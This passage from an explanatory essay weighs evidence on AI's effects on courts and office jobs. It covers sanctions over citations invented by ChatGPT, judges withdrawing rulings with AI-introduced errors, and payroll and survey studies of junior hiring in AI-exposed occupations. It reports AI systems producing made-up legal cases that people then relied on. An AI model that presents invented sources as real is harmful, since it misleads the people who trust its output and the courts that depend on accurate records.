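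Courts can punish offenders as well as limit submissions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide list of rulings on invented material grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to about 500 by that November. This is a tiny share of all litigation, though the list covers only the inventions that someone noticed. Judges have imposed larger fines, and some require lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew their own rulings because their staff had used AI and the rulings contained errors. Those rulings are better evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's argument about borrowed expertise than the lawyers' mistakes, because judges' offices are supposed to catch such errors.

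Weiss was right that making writing easier would strain institutions that rely on it taking effort. So far, the conferences and courts still work, with more rules and checking. A rise in workload is not enough to support Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that AI will destroy such institutions. Stronger evidence would be that judges or reviewers can no longer tell good work from bad.

### Have office jobs begun to disappear?

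In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a numerical forecast similar to Drago and Laine's claim about junior office staff. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was about 4.2% when he spoke and still below 4.5% in early 2026, but the forecast has not failed, because its period runs until 2030.

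The strongest early evidence for his view came from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. For half of a group of jobs to disappear in five years, about 10% of the original number would have to go each year, which is roughly twice the pace they found for young workers.

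Critics have a good alternative explanation: American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. Job advertisements for programmers began to fall months before ChatGPT appeared that November. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which removes shocks that affect a whole company equally, but a company short of money might cut its junior programmers before its junior nurses. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared firms instead, and found that those that adopted AI reduced junior employment relative to those that did not, mainly by hiring fewer people. This suggests that AI played a part, although the firms that adopted it may have been planning to restructure anyway.

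Studies of the wider labour market have found much less. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab reported that the mix of American occupations was not changing unusually fast. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours through 2024. In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

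These findings are compatible, because a firm can leave junior posts empty without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who takes a job in a café instead of an office does not count as unemployed. AI has probably reduced some junior hiring, but the evidence does not show the general loss of office work that Drago and Laine's argument depends on.

Most of these studies also describe systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The effect of a chatbot that drafted emails for Danish clerks in 2024 is weak evidence about the effect of an AI agent that can do a clerk's whole job. A better test would compare junior hiring in 2027 at firms that had given whole tasks to such agents with junior hiring at similar firms that had not.

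Some effects will take longer to appear, however capable AI systems become. A law firm that stopped training juniors in 2024 would not run short of experienced partners until the 2030s. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe would take even longer, because people would have to lose their economic importance before governments stopped listening to them. A sharp fall in office employment by 2030 would confirm only that people were losing their jobs, not that governments had stopped listening to voters.
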